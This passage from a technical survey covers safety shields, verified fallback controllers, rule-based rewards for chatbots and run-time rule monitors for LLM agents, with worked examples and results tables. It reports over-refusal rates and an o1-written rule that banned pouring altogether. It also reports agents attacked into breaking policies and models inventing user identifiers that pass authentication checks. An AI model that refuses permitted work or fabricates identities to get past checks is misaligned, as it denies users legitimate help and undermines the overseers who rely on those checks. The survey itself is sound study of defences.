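Wide bounds can make a shield impossible. Suppose the supply pressure sometimes drops, so that an open valve delivers only 0.5 litres per second while 1 litre per second flows out. The tank can then run dry even with the valve open. If the expert includes this possibility in the model, the game has no winning states, and the program can report this before anyone installs the tank. If the expert leaves it out, the program produces a shield with a proof that doesn't apply to the real tank.

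### From whole litres to continuous quantities

A game needs a finite number of states, but most machines have quantities that vary continuously. Replacing each measurement with true-or-false statements makes the number of states finite, though *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that the resulting shield can require impossible outputs.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a car engine whose air-fuel ratio has an error μ. The rule requires |μ| < 0.2 in one mode and |μ| < 0.02 after a switch to another. A shield that treats these as unrelated statements may require an output that makes the second true and the first false, which is impossible because any |μ| below 0.02 is also below 0.2. They therefore exclude impossible combinations before they solve the game.

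They also found that a correction can satisfy the rule and still be bad for the engine. Both −0.19 and 0 satisfy |μ| < 0.2, but the engine needs a stable signal, so a sudden jump to −0.19 is unlikely to be good for it. Their shield therefore has a criterion for choosing smooth corrections.

### A simple controller behind the neural network

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) start with a trained neural network, which is too complicated to verify directly, and look for a much simpler controller that imitates it and that a program can prove safe. Their method does not use the finite game.

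The expert supplies equations for how the system moves, limits on any disturbance, and the sets of starting and unsafe states. The expert also chooses two templates with unknown coefficients. The first is for the controller and is typically a weighted sum of the measurements. The second is a polynomial inequality of fixed degree that describes an invariant, a region that the system never leaves once inside.

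Here is what this could look like for a different tank, with invented numbers. A pump adds or removes u litres per second. There is also an unmetered inflow d, which the expert believes is between −0.5 and 0.5 (a negative value is a leak). The level L starts between 20 and 80 litres, and the templates are

- controller: u = θ₁·L + θ₀
- invariant: L² + c₁·L + c₀ ≤ 0

Suppose the program arrives at u = 1.25 − 0.025·L for the controller and L² − 100·L + 900 ≤ 0 for the invariant, which holds for levels from 10 to 90. The proof has to establish three things:

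1. Every starting state is in the region. It is, since 20 to 80 lies within 10 to 90.
2. No unsafe state is in the region. This also holds, since the tank is neither empty nor full anywhere between 10 and 90.
3. From any state in the region, one step of the controller leads to another state in the region, whatever the disturbance. At 90 litres the pump removes 1 litre, so the next level is between 88.5 and 89.5. At 10 litres it adds 1, so the next level is between 10.5 and 11.5. Levels in between also stay inside.

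The third condition makes the guarantee last indefinitely, because the same argument applies again after every step.

For real systems with several variables, a program finds the coefficients in a loop:

1. **Fitting.** The program looks for θ values that make the simple controller behave as much like the network as possible in simulation, with a heavy penalty for unsafe runs.
2. **Verification.** A solver looks for invariant coefficients that meet the three conditions. If it finds none, the program tries again with a smaller set of starting states.
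3. **Counterexample.** The program looks for a starting state that no verified region covers yet, and fits another controller around it. If the first region for the tank had covered only 10 to 70 litres, a starting level of 75 would be a counterexample.
4. When there are no counterexamples left, the program combines the controllers, and each one is responsible for its own region.

A failed verification doesn't prove that a controller is unsafe. A higher-degree polynomial might describe a region that works, but it takes longer to find.

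The network still makes most of the decisions. At each step, the shield uses the equations to predict the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the verified region, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over for that step. For example, if the level is 85 and the network's action would add 6 litres, the predicted level is 91, which is outside the region, so the simple controller removes 0.875 litres instead.

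The prediction has to allow for disturbances. Adding 4.8 litres at a level of 85 would raise the level to 89.8, which is inside the region, but an unmetered inflow of 0.5 would then push it to 90.3, which is outside.

### How often the simple controller took over

One of the test systems was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. The neural network alone reached an unsafe state in 60 of 1,000 simulated runs. With the shield, none of the runs became unsafe, and the simple controller replaced only 65 of the network's 5 million decisions. The shield increased the running time by about 10%. For an 18-variable system of oscillators, the simple controller replaced about 2% of the decisions, and the running time increased by about 20%.

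These rates are low because the network was already good and rarely came near the edge of the verified region. The 65 replacements can't be compared directly with the 60 unsafe runs, because one run may need several replacements and some may be unnecessary.

Zhu and colleagues also changed the pendulum's mass and length after training. Instead of retraining the network, they built a new shield from the corrected equations. This is how they achieve the safety their abstract claims even in environments that nobody anticipated during training, though someone still has to notice the change and supply the new equations.

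The proof assumes that the equations are right, that disturbances stay within their limits, that the system starts in the permitted set, and that the measurements are accurate. In the tank example, if the unmetered inflow reaches 1.5 litres per second instead of 0.5, the tank can overflow even though the simple controller does what the proof describes. At 90 litres the pump removes 1 litre per second, so after one second the level rises to 90.5 and leaves the region. If the inflow continues, the tank overflows, because even at 100 litres the pump removes only 1.25 litres per second.

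### Shields that allow some risk

For many systems, a realistic model has no state from which safety can be guaranteed. A drone in gusty wind may collide with something whatever its controller does, and a tank with an unreliable water supply can run dry. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) proposes shields that limit the probability of a violation. In tests on Pac-Man and on service robots, agents with these shields needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

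The expert now provides a model with probabilities, a time horizon of h steps and a risk limit ε. The horizon is necessary because even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain if the system runs for long enough. The program calculates the lowest achievable risk for each state s:

x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and x is 1 for every unsafe state and 0 for every other state when no steps remain. The shield allows an action if the risk after taking it is at most ε, assuming the agent then acts as safely as possible.

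Könighofer and colleagues show the weakness of that assumption with a small example. An agent passes through four states. In each state, action A is safe and action B leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The risk limit for the whole trip is 0.1. The shield allows B in every state, because B followed only by A has a risk of exactly 0.1. It therefore never blocks an agent that takes B all four times, although that agent's risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

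The shield could keep track of the risks already taken and allow B only once, but Könighofer and colleagues note that such methods tend to be overcautious and hard to compute. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield for probabilistic safety can both keep every agent safe and never interfere with an agent that already obeys the rule, although a shield with an absolute guarantee can do both.

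In the four-state example, a shield that observes only the actions can't distinguish an agent that respects the risk limit from one that exceeds it. Suppose an agent tosses a coin in each of the first two states, takes B if it comes up heads, and takes A in the other two states. Its overall risk is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, which is within the limit, but in a quarter of its runs it tries to take B twice. If the shield blocks the second B, it interferes with an agent that obeys the rule. If it allows the second B, it must also allow it for an agent that always takes B twice, whose risk is 19%.

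*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prioritizes the guarantee and proves that an agent trained with its shield stays within the safety limit. The method needs a larger set of states and actions, which can slow learning. The proof also requires knowing the true probability of every safety-relevant event. The paper acknowledges that this is a strong assumption and notes that most shielding methods make it.

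*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this assumption by learning the model and giving each probability as an interval. If a valve jams with a probability somewhere between 1% and 4%, the shield uses whichever value is worse. When no action is safe enough, the shield allows only actions within a set margin of the safest one. For example, if the expert requires a 95% chance of staying safe and the available actions offer 90%, 89% and 70%, a margin of 2 percentage points would let the agent choose between the first two.

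Allowing a little risk can also help the agent learn. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a simulated drone delivers packages between buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind pushes it sideways. With a risk limit of 3% or 5% over 20 steps, the drone learned faster and earned more than it did without a shield. With a limit of zero, it took a long detour around the buildings and earned less. Collisions during training decreased as the limit became stricter.

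### Repairing an assumption that fails

Probabilities don't help if the model leaves out an event. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with that case by changing the assumptions about the environment while the system runs. It uses GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic in which every specification has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system provides these guarantees". Computing a shield is much faster in GR(1) than in full temporal logic, which matters if the system has to recompute the shield during operation.

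The program checks for observations that contradict an assumption. When it finds one, it revises the specification using inductive logic programming, the technique that the Verona group used to learn rules from traces, and then computes a new shield.

In the first tank, the assumption would be that the level rises by at most 2 litres per second. If the agent opens the valve at 50 litres and the level reaches 53 within a second, the program can raise the assumed limit to 3 litres per second, and the new shield will forbid opening the valve above 90 litres. This is much better than a shield that stops working the first time its assumption is wrong.

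If the first surprise comes at 93 litres, the repair is too late because every option already breaks part of the rule. The repaired assumption may also be wrong, since an inflow of 3 litres today doesn't rule out 4 tomorrow. The paper claims that safety is formally guaranteed across repairs, but for the tank this can only hold under the revised assumptions.

When changing the assumptions isn't enough, the program may also revise the guarantees, which are the expert's requirements. This may be acceptable for a rule about valve wear, but an engineer would probably want to approve a change to a rule about overflow first.

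### Letting a foundation model write the first draft

Writing the rule and the model takes a lot of work, and foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as language models) could do some of it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for vehicles, drones and other physical systems. It suggests that these models could extract requirements from documents, translate expert knowledge into logical statements, propose abstractions and identify missing assumptions.

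They don't want anyone to trust the drafts. In their proposal, independent tools check whether a draft

- is written correctly and uses consistent types;
- can be satisfied at all;
- can be traced back to a requirement;
- agrees with how the system has behaved so far.

At run time, a monitor watches the learned controller, and a verified controller takes over if necessary, much as in the work of Zhu and colleagues. Each component also lists the conditions under which it is reliable, and reports "unknown" or reduced reliability when they don't hold. The water tank shield gives no such signal when it enters the paradise state.

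These checks would catch many bad drafts, but a plausible wrong number could pass them. Suppose a language model reads the manual for the tank's valve and writes that the inflow is at most 2 litres per second, but the installed valve delivers 3. The statement is well formed, the game has winning states, and the number comes from the manual, so the error passes every check except the comparison with past behaviour. That comparison can expose it only if the records include a moment when the valve delivered more than 2 litres per second. An engineer could create such a record by opening the valve fully at a low water level and measuring the flow.

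## Written rules for language models and their agents

The rules so far restrict machines whose situation is described by measurements, such as a glucose level or the amount of water in a tank. Experts also write rules for language models, which work with text. During training, these rules can form part of the reward. At run time, they can check each action before it is taken by an agent, which is a language model that can call tools such as a file system or a payment service. Both uses require a way to determine whether a condition like "the reply is judgmental" or "the user has agreed" is true.

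### Propositions, classes and weights

Developers commonly train a chatbot with human feedback. Annotators rate replies, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to score well. When the safety policy changes, the annotators may have to redo their ratings. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI replaced most of the safety ratings with written rules.

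The experts decide which requests call for a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal (for messages about self-harm) or a full answer. They then write propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". For each type of response, rules sort combinations of propositions into classes, from ideal replies to replies with disallowed content.

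A second language model, the grader, reads the request and the reply and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σᵢ wᵢ · φᵢ(p, c)

Here p is the request, c is the reply, and R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings. The φᵢ are the probabilities of the propositions and classes, and the weights wᵢ are the free parameters.

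To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies of different quality to each of about 6,700 requests. The program then minimises the average, over pairs of replies to the same request, of

max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse reply) − R_tot(better reply))

This loss is zero once every better reply scores at least 1 higher than the worse replies it is compared with. The experts' rules determine which reply is better, and the data determine how large the weights must be to enforce that order. People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

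### Scoring one reply

Suppose a user asks for malware, and the chatbot replies that it can't help and that the user should be ashamed. The grader gives "refuses" a probability of 0.98, "judgmental" 0.95 and "contains disallowed content" 0.01 (invented numbers). Multiplying these gives the probability of each class, in a simplified version with four classes:

- ideal (refuses, not judgmental, nothing disallowed): 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.05
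- imperfect style (refuses, judgmental, nothing disallowed): 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.92
- wrong behaviour (no refusal, nothing disallowed): 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.02
- disallowed content: 0.01

Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand, which for these classes were 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. With those weights, the rules give the reply 0.05 + 0.31 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.34. The next table compares it with two other replies, again with invented scores:

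| Reply | Helpfulness | Rules | Total | Total with tripled weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polite refusal | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 3.65 |
| Scolding refusal | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.34 | 2.02 |
| Working malware | 3.00 | −0.98 | 2.02 | 0.06 |

With the original weights, the malware reply ranks first because the helpfulness model gives it such a high score. Tripling the weights puts the replies in the right order with score gaps of more than 1, so the loss falls to zero.

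### Unsafe replies and needless refusals

The main comparison used models about the size of GPT-4. Researchers from the team judged the answers to 353 requests without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Safety training | Unsafe replies | Needless refusals | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (helpfulness only) | 6.4% | 1.9% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% | 91.7 |
| Written rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 97.1 |

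F1 here combines the share of replies that are safe with the share of acceptable requests that the model answers. The model without safety training has a higher F1 than the one trained on human ratings, so F1 is a poor guide for anyone who thinks an unsafe reply is worse than a needless refusal. The model trained on human ratings was also the safest on unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. A moderation model flagged 1% of its replies, compared with 4% for the model trained with written rules and 26% for the one without safety training.

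The human baseline depended heavily on how the researchers collected the ratings. The first version refused every acceptable request in the test, because too few of the rated examples were refusals marked as bad. The researchers added such examples before running the comparison above, and a better-balanced data set might have reduced the 15.3% further.

Mu and colleagues also tested their hand-set weights, on a smaller model. (The original table seems to have two column headings swapped. The figures here follow the accompanying text.)

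| Weights | Unsafe replies | Needless refusals | Refusals in the ideal style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted | 5.5% | 6.3% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 3.8% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% | 67.5% |

Fitting reduced needless refusals and improved the style, but both sets of hand-set weights produced fewer unsafe replies.

### From rules to rubrics

OpenAI wrote in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had applied rule-based rewards to its models. The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards* reports that OpenAI said it had used the method since GPT-4's launch.

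Researchers now usually call such a list of criteria a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for judging replies to a particular prompt, and notes that ambiguous wording affects training. *QUBRIC* (2026) designs prompts and rubrics together, for tasks whose answers a program can't simply check.

*RUBAS* (2026) applies rubrics to agents, whose tool calls matter as well as their words. One of its baselines adapts a simpler rule-based reward that Sha and colleagues proposed in 2025. The agent earns its ordinary completion reward only if it

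- calls a tool, when the request is harmless;
- calls tools from a safe list and no others, when the request is sensitive;
- refuses and calls no tool, when the request is harmful.

These rules have no weights to fit and are crude. For example, an agent gets no credit for correctly answering a harmless question without needing a tool. A rubric with several criteria can give partial credit.

### A rule for a bank transfer

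Training changes what a model tends to do, but it can't stop a particular payment. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for rules that can. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Their introductory example protects a user whose agent can send money:

- trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer
- condition: the recipient is not a verified family member
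- response: ask the user

Suppose the user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, who is the user's son.

1. The language model proposes the transfer, and AgentSpec intercepts it before it takes effect.
2. The trigger matches, so AgentSpec runs the condition, which is a small Python function.
3. Bob is a verified family member. The condition is false, and the transfer goes ahead.
4. If the agent has picked a new employee called Bob instead, the condition is true. The agent pauses, and the user approves the transfer or cancels it.

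AgentSpec can also stop the agent, carry out an action the author chose in advance, or tell the model about the violation and let it plan again. A rule with several conditions applies only when all of them are true.

A condition in an AgentSpec rule can contain a number, such as a payment limit. The rule is then effectively a template, but the author has to choose the number because AgentSpec has no step that fits it to data. A bank could fit the limit to past transfers that customers approved or cancelled.

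### How many violations the rules stopped

Wang and colleagues tested rules for three kinds of agent. They wrote one set by hand and had OpenAI's o1 model write another. They gave o1 a description of the agent and a few sample rules, along with examples of risky cases for every agent except the car.

| Agent | Test set | Human-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming agent | RedCode-Exec, 750 risky instructions | flagged 333 of 422 attempts to run code | caught 87% of risky code |
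| Simulated household robot | SafeAgentBench, 250 risky tasks | stopped every hazardous task | stopped 96% |
| Self-driving car | FixDrive, 8 traffic scenarios | all 8 legal | 5 of 8 legal |

The programming agent declined many of the instructions by itself, leaving only 422 attempts. Of these, 333 (79%) were flagged, although the figure in the abstract is over 90%. Excluding the 58 unflagged attempts whose code didn't contain the requested flaw raises the share to 91%. The researchers also judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

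In the household test, the robot completed 58.6% of safe tasks without the rules and 54.3% with them. Checking the conditions took one to three milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds, though waiting for a user's approval can take much longer.

Some of the rules o1 wrote covered only the sensitive files in the examples and missed similar ones. Given a vague requirement not to pour liquids where the result would be unsafe, o1 banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Its collision rule made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the human-written rule adjusted following and overtaking distances.

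The 96% figure for the household robot is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe it both as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped and as the rules' precision. The share of risky cases stopped is the recall, which they report as 71%, so the two descriptions can't both be right.

### A second test, and a repaired rule

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, tested the human-written AgentSpec rules on new runs of programming and household agents.

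| Method | Code, precision | Code, recall | Household, precision | Household, recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSpec's expert rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.327 |
| Language model with ten labelled examples | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.842 | 0.923 |
| Expert rules after repair | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.942 |

The expert rules did much worse here than when their authors tested them. On code, nearly half the flags were false alarms. On household tasks, the rules missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs, and a language model with a handful of examples and no expert rule did far better. Part of the gap may come from a broader definition of "unsafe", which includes ignoring collision risks and using too much force on fragile objects. Ma and colleagues also had a reason to look for weaknesses, since they were proposing an improvement.

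Their improvement repairs expert rules using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It relies on ILASP, the program with which the Verona group learned rules from planner traces. Here is their example for an agent that handles files:

1. The original rule flags every destructive command.
2. Users label some flagged runs as safe, because the agent was deleting temporary files. ILASP finds that "is a temporary file" separates these runs from the dangerous ones, and the program adds it as an exception.
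3. The rule misses some dangerous deletions that go through a different library function. The program adds a second branch that flags any use of that function.

The new branch has no exception for temporary files, so the rule now flags an agent that uses the function to clear a temporary folder. If users label those runs safe, another round can fix this. The experts still have to supply the vocabulary, which contained 16 to 24 conditions for each kind of agent.

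The scores after repair are probably too high. Ma and colleagues say the repair program had not seen the runs used for scoring, but the household scores cover all 52 unsafe runs in the data set. The expert rules' own scores don't have this problem, because nobody fitted those rules to these runs.

### Rules from a policy document

An organisation often has its rules in writing already, in a handbook that no program can execute. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use GPT-4o to turn such documents into logic. The model

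1. extracts each policy, with its definitions, scope and source;
2. translates it into a rule about actions and conditions;
3. rewrites vague rules so that a program can check each condition;
4. merges duplicates, after which a human expert may correct the result.

From the handbook of GitLab, a platform for software development, the process produced this rule:

- (is_confidential_data ∧ ¬user_authorized) → ¬delete_data

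When an agent is about to delete something, ShieldAgent looks up the rules on deletion and uses search tools and smaller models to decide whether each condition is true. It then compares two possibilities, deleting and not deleting. The probability of each is proportional to exp(Σ θᵣ), summed over the rules it obeys, where θᵣ is the weight of rule r. ShieldAgent allows the action if

P(delete) − P(don't delete) ≥ ε

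Suppose the data are confidential, the user hasn't authorised the deletion, and the rule above is the only relevant one. Deleting breaks the rule and not deleting obeys it. With a weight of 2, the probability is 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.12 for deleting and 0.88 for not deleting, so the difference is −0.76. With a weight of 0.5, the difference is −0.24. If ε is −0.3, ShieldAgent blocks the deletion when the weight is 2 and allows it when the weight is 0.5.

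Labelled runs determine the weights, so the data can make a written prohibition less than strictly binding. Chen and colleagues want this flexibility because some extracted rules are wrong, and enforcing them all strictly would block too many harmless actions. A hard clause in a MAX-SMT problem, by contrast, must always be satisfied. An organisation that can't accept exceptions to a particular rule would have to enforce it separately.

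Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on 3,110 recorded runs on six websites. Half of the runs were safe, and the rest broke at least one policy after an attack on the agent. The ranges cover two kinds of attack:

| Method | Accuracy | False blocks | Seconds per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 73–76% | 7–8% | 6–7 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 82% | 15–18% | 75–80 |
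| GuardAgent, an earlier model-based guard | 81–85% | 11–14% | 59–62 |
| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 31–34 |

All four methods received the same policies, so the gains come from how ShieldAgent organises and checks the rules. Half the runs were safe, so its accuracy and false-block rate imply that it missed about 13% of the unsafe ones.

When ShieldAgent gave the agent feedback at every step in live use, the share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 23% to 51% on GitLab and from 68% to 81% on a map website.

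### Guards and rule systems of 2026

Some newer guards are models trained to recognise dangerous tool calls, with no explicit rules to check. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that its guard cut successful attacks on AgentDojo, a public test for agents, from 25.1% to 1.2% without reducing useful work. On a second test, successful attacks fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but useful work also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%. Each check took 0.6 seconds, hundreds of times as long as checking AgentSpec's conditions. *ToolSafe* (2026) presents a rival guard model and reports that AGrail, a guard agent that works through checklists, was much less accurate and about eight times slower.

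*RAIL Guard* (2026) found smaller benefits from checking agents. The checks raised safety from 89.4% to at most 92.9%, with a false alarm rate of about 2% and no measurable loss in completed tasks. In system administration, 16.5% of runs remained unsafe even with every check on.

Other systems keep explicit rules but also account for later steps in a task. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes Pro2Guard, which extends AgentSpec's approach. Pro2Guard models an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain and intervenes when the probability of reaching an unsafe state gets too high, much as a probabilistic shield does. In *Soteria* (2026), a language model drafts formal rules from documents such as an airline's cancellation policy, and a separate step validates them. When Soteria's monitor blocks a tool call, a verified plan gives the agent another way to finish the task. *MENTOR* (2026) compares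 shields partly by whether they track duties, so that an agent can't end a task while it still owes the user something.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates run-time monitors such as AgentSpec as the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety gains. It adds that these monitors' guarantees cover only the next step or the next few steps.

### Conditions without a sensor

The speed-control robot gets its probabilities from a sensor with known error rates, but no sensor measures whether a user has consented to a deletion. Unless the software has recorded the consent, a language model has to infer it from the conversation.

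That judgement can be wrong, and the logic does not correct the error. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, 50 of them without the user's consent. The judge wrongly finds consent in 10% of the cases without it, and misses it in 4% of the cases with it. The rule "delete only with consent" then lets 5 unauthorised deletions through and blocks 38 authorised ones, even though the rule itself is correct. A formal proof about the rule would not catch these errors, because it would take the judge's answers as given.

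These error rates are invented but realistic. On a public test of whether web agents respect user consent, ShieldAgent was right 91.4% of the time and wrongly blocked 4.2% of the safe runs. The largest version of Mu and colleagues' grader judged 94% of propositions correctly, the next largest 75% and the smallest 44%. Many rules also combine several conditions. A grader that is right 94% of the time on each of three conditions gets all three right only 83% of the time, if its errors are independent.

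An engineer can treat the judge's probability like the robot's and write a template such as "delete only if the probability of consent is at least x". Mu and colleagues did something similar when they evaluated their models, using the 518 labelled replies to set a threshold for each proposition. But a judge's 0.9 can't be taken to mean that nine out of ten such users consented unless someone has checked it against labelled cases. Repeating the question also helps less than listening twice in the Tiger problem, where each roar is independent evidence, because the same model reading the same conversation will probably repeat its mistake.

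It's often safer for a rule to check a record than to rely on a model's judgement. A bank can check the recipient's account number against a list that the user has verified, instead of letting a model decide which Bob the user means. AgentSpec's request for approval creates a record of consent, though users who get too many requests may start approving them without reading them. The record has to come from outside the agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that models sometimes make up user identifiers that pass an authentication check, so the check should take the user's identity from the login system.

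Some conditions can't be turned into records, such as whether a reply is judgmental, which depends on its wording, or whether a document is confidential, which may depend on what it says. For such conditions, an engineer can measure the judge's errors on labelled cases from the agent's own work, and have the agent ask a person before any action that would be hard to undo.

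## What the cases share, and what happens when the expert is wrong

A correct rule can still fail if a language model misjudges whether a user has consented. The rule can also be wrong, and the damage then depends on what the expert fixed and what the data could still change. The table lists both for each case, along with the data-only method it was compared with.

| Case | Expert fixed | Data fixed | Data-only method | What each side received |
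| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiger audit | form of three rules, symmetry of the doors, x₃ > 0.9 | two thresholds | isolation forest | same traces; only the audit had the template |
| Robot shield | form of the full-speed rule, 5% risk limit | two thresholds | none | the unshielded planner had the same simulator but no rule |
| Rules learned from traces | vocabulary, maximum rule length | conditions and thresholds | recurrent neural network | rules: 1,000 runs and a planner with a simulator; network: 20,000 runs |
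| Insulin monitor | 12 templates from a hazard analysis | a limit for each template and patient | decision tree, two neural networks | only the rules had the hazard analysis |
| Policy and limits learned together | form of the limit, labels for runs | value of the limit, policy | none | one comparison agent had no limits, the other the true ones |
| Water tank shield | complete rule, bounds on the flow | nothing | unshielded learner | only the shield had the flow bounds |
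| Pendulum shield | equations of motion, form of the controller and invariant | coefficients | unshielded network | only the shield had the verified region |
| Chatbot reward | propositions, ranking of replies | weights | training on human safety ratings | rules: written ranking and 518 labelled replies; baseline: human ratings |
| Repaired agent rules | original rules, vocabulary | exceptions and extra conditions | language model with examples | repair: expert rules and labelled runs; model: ten labelled runs |

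The rule-based methods and the methods they were compared with never started with the same information, so when the rules did better, it was partly because of the expert's knowledge. The insulin, chatbot and agent studies help to separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of fitted numbers or repairs, because they also tested the expert's rules, in some form, without them.

### Why a good template needs little data

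An expert's template reduces the number of rules that could be fitted to the data. For the simplest template, "open if p is at least x", a short calculation shows how much this helps. The calculation assumes that a true threshold exists, that every decision in the trace follows it, and that the decisions are independent samples of the situations the agent meets.

The program picks any x that fits all the samples. If x is too high, the rule misjudges the situations between the true threshold and x. It misjudges more than 5% of all situations only if no sample fell into the 5% just above the true threshold. The chance that n samples all miss that stretch is 0.95ⁿ. The same holds for the 5% just below the threshold, so the chance that the rule misjudges more than 5% of situations is at most 2 · 0.95ⁿ, which is 4.5% for 74 samples.

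So about 74 samples are enough to be 95% confident that the error is at most 5%. (The exact minimum is 72. The figure of 74 comes from a common approximation, n ≥ ln(2/δ)/ε, where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure.)

Learning the structure as well takes more samples, but the number grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate rules. If a program chooses among N candidates and one of them is right, ln(N/δ)/ε samples are enough, which is 266 for the 29,500 candidates in the rock-sampling study. The learned rules in that study needed about 800 whole runs to settle, which shows how far real traces are from the assumptions behind this formula. Planners make mistakes, and successive beliefs within a run are similar, so 3,500 decisions from 100 runs hold less information than 3,500 independent ones.

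Even with a 5% error, the speed-control robot would get one or two of its 35 decisions wrong in each run. The error rate also weights situations by how often they appear in the trace, so a threshold can meet the 5% standard and still be wrong in a rare situation where a mistake is deadly.

If the template is wrong, more data will give a more precise estimate of the error but won't reduce it. Suppose a robot carries a load half the time. It should drive fast at a probability of at least 0.95 when loaded and at least 0.80 when empty, but the template has a single threshold, x. Whether the robot is loaded or empty, 20% of its situations fall between 0.80 and 0.95. Any x in that range is too low for the loaded robot or too high for the empty one, so the rule is wrong in 10% of all situations.

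### A wrong number

The calculation assumed that the planner follows the true rule. When it mostly doesn't, the expert's number can decide what the audit finds. Here is an invented trace for the template "open if and only if p is at least x", where p is the probability of treasure behind the door:

| p | Openings | Listens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.97 | 70 | 0 |

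In the Tiger problem, only the openings at 0.97 are justified. The other 80 are premature, and all 50 listens are correct. A solver that tries to break as few clauses as possible has these options:

| Value of x | Decisions that break the rule | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| up to 0.50 | 50 listens | 50 |
| above 0.50, up to 0.85 | 60 openings, 10 listens | 70 |
| above 0.85, up to 0.97 | 80 openings | 80 |
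| above 0.97 | 150 openings | 150 |

Without a hard requirement, the solver chooses an x of at most 0.50. The rule then accepts every premature opening, and the audit flags the 50 correct listens. XPOMCP's distance test would help only slightly. If x is 0.50, the test would treat the 40 listens at 0.50 as near misses because they are right at the limit. It would still flag the 10 listens at 0.85 as unexpected and miss the 80 premature openings.

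With the hard requirement x > 0.9, the solver has to accept 80 violations, which are exactly the premature openings. They are far enough from the limit to pass the distance test. A weaker requirement of x > 0.6 would help less, because the solver would choose a value up to 0.85, flag the 60 openings at 0.50 along with 10 correct listens, and miss the 20 openings at 0.85.

The solver enforces a wrong requirement as strictly as a correct one. If the expert demands x > 0.999, all 150 openings break the rule, and the 70 correct ones are just far enough from the limit to count as unexpected. With a demand of x > 0.98, the distance test would not count those 70 as unexpected. If the expert instead demands x < 0.8, a shield with the resulting rule lets the agent open a door at 0.85, even if the rule is fitted to the trace of a perfect planner.

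A hard requirement changes the fit only when the trace would otherwise lead to a value that the requirement forbids. If the planner is mostly right, a correct requirement changes little and a wrong one does harm. The requirement keeps the audit from failing when faulty decisions outnumber the correct ones that would contradict them, as the 80 openings outnumber the 50 listens here, and the requirement is strict enough to exclude every group of faults.

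An engineer can detect the disagreement by fitting the template with and without the requirement. In the example, x jumps from 0.50 to 0.97. A parameter that ends up exactly at the expert's bound, like the 0.8 in rock sampling, is a similar sign. Neither sign shows whether the expert or the planner is wrong.

Outcomes can reveal the problem, since about half of the 60 openings at 0.50 would end with the tiger, but XPOMCP fits its rules to beliefs and actions and does not use rewards. The insulin monitor and the method of Yifru and Baheri are less prone to this problem because they fit their limits to runs labelled by whether they were harmful. Frequent harm counts as evidence against the policy, although such labels can still leave a limit too strict.

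### A wrong structure

Mazzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical expert who writes the speed rule backwards, so that the robot should drive fast only when it is confident that the segment is very hard to navigate. They expect that many decisions would then count as unexpected. The most extreme would be a fast move at 99% confidence that the path is clear, which is so obviously sensible that the expert would see the mistake in the template. Mazzi gives a similar example in his thesis, with a fast move at a 0% probability of clutter. Both examples are illustrations, not experimental results.

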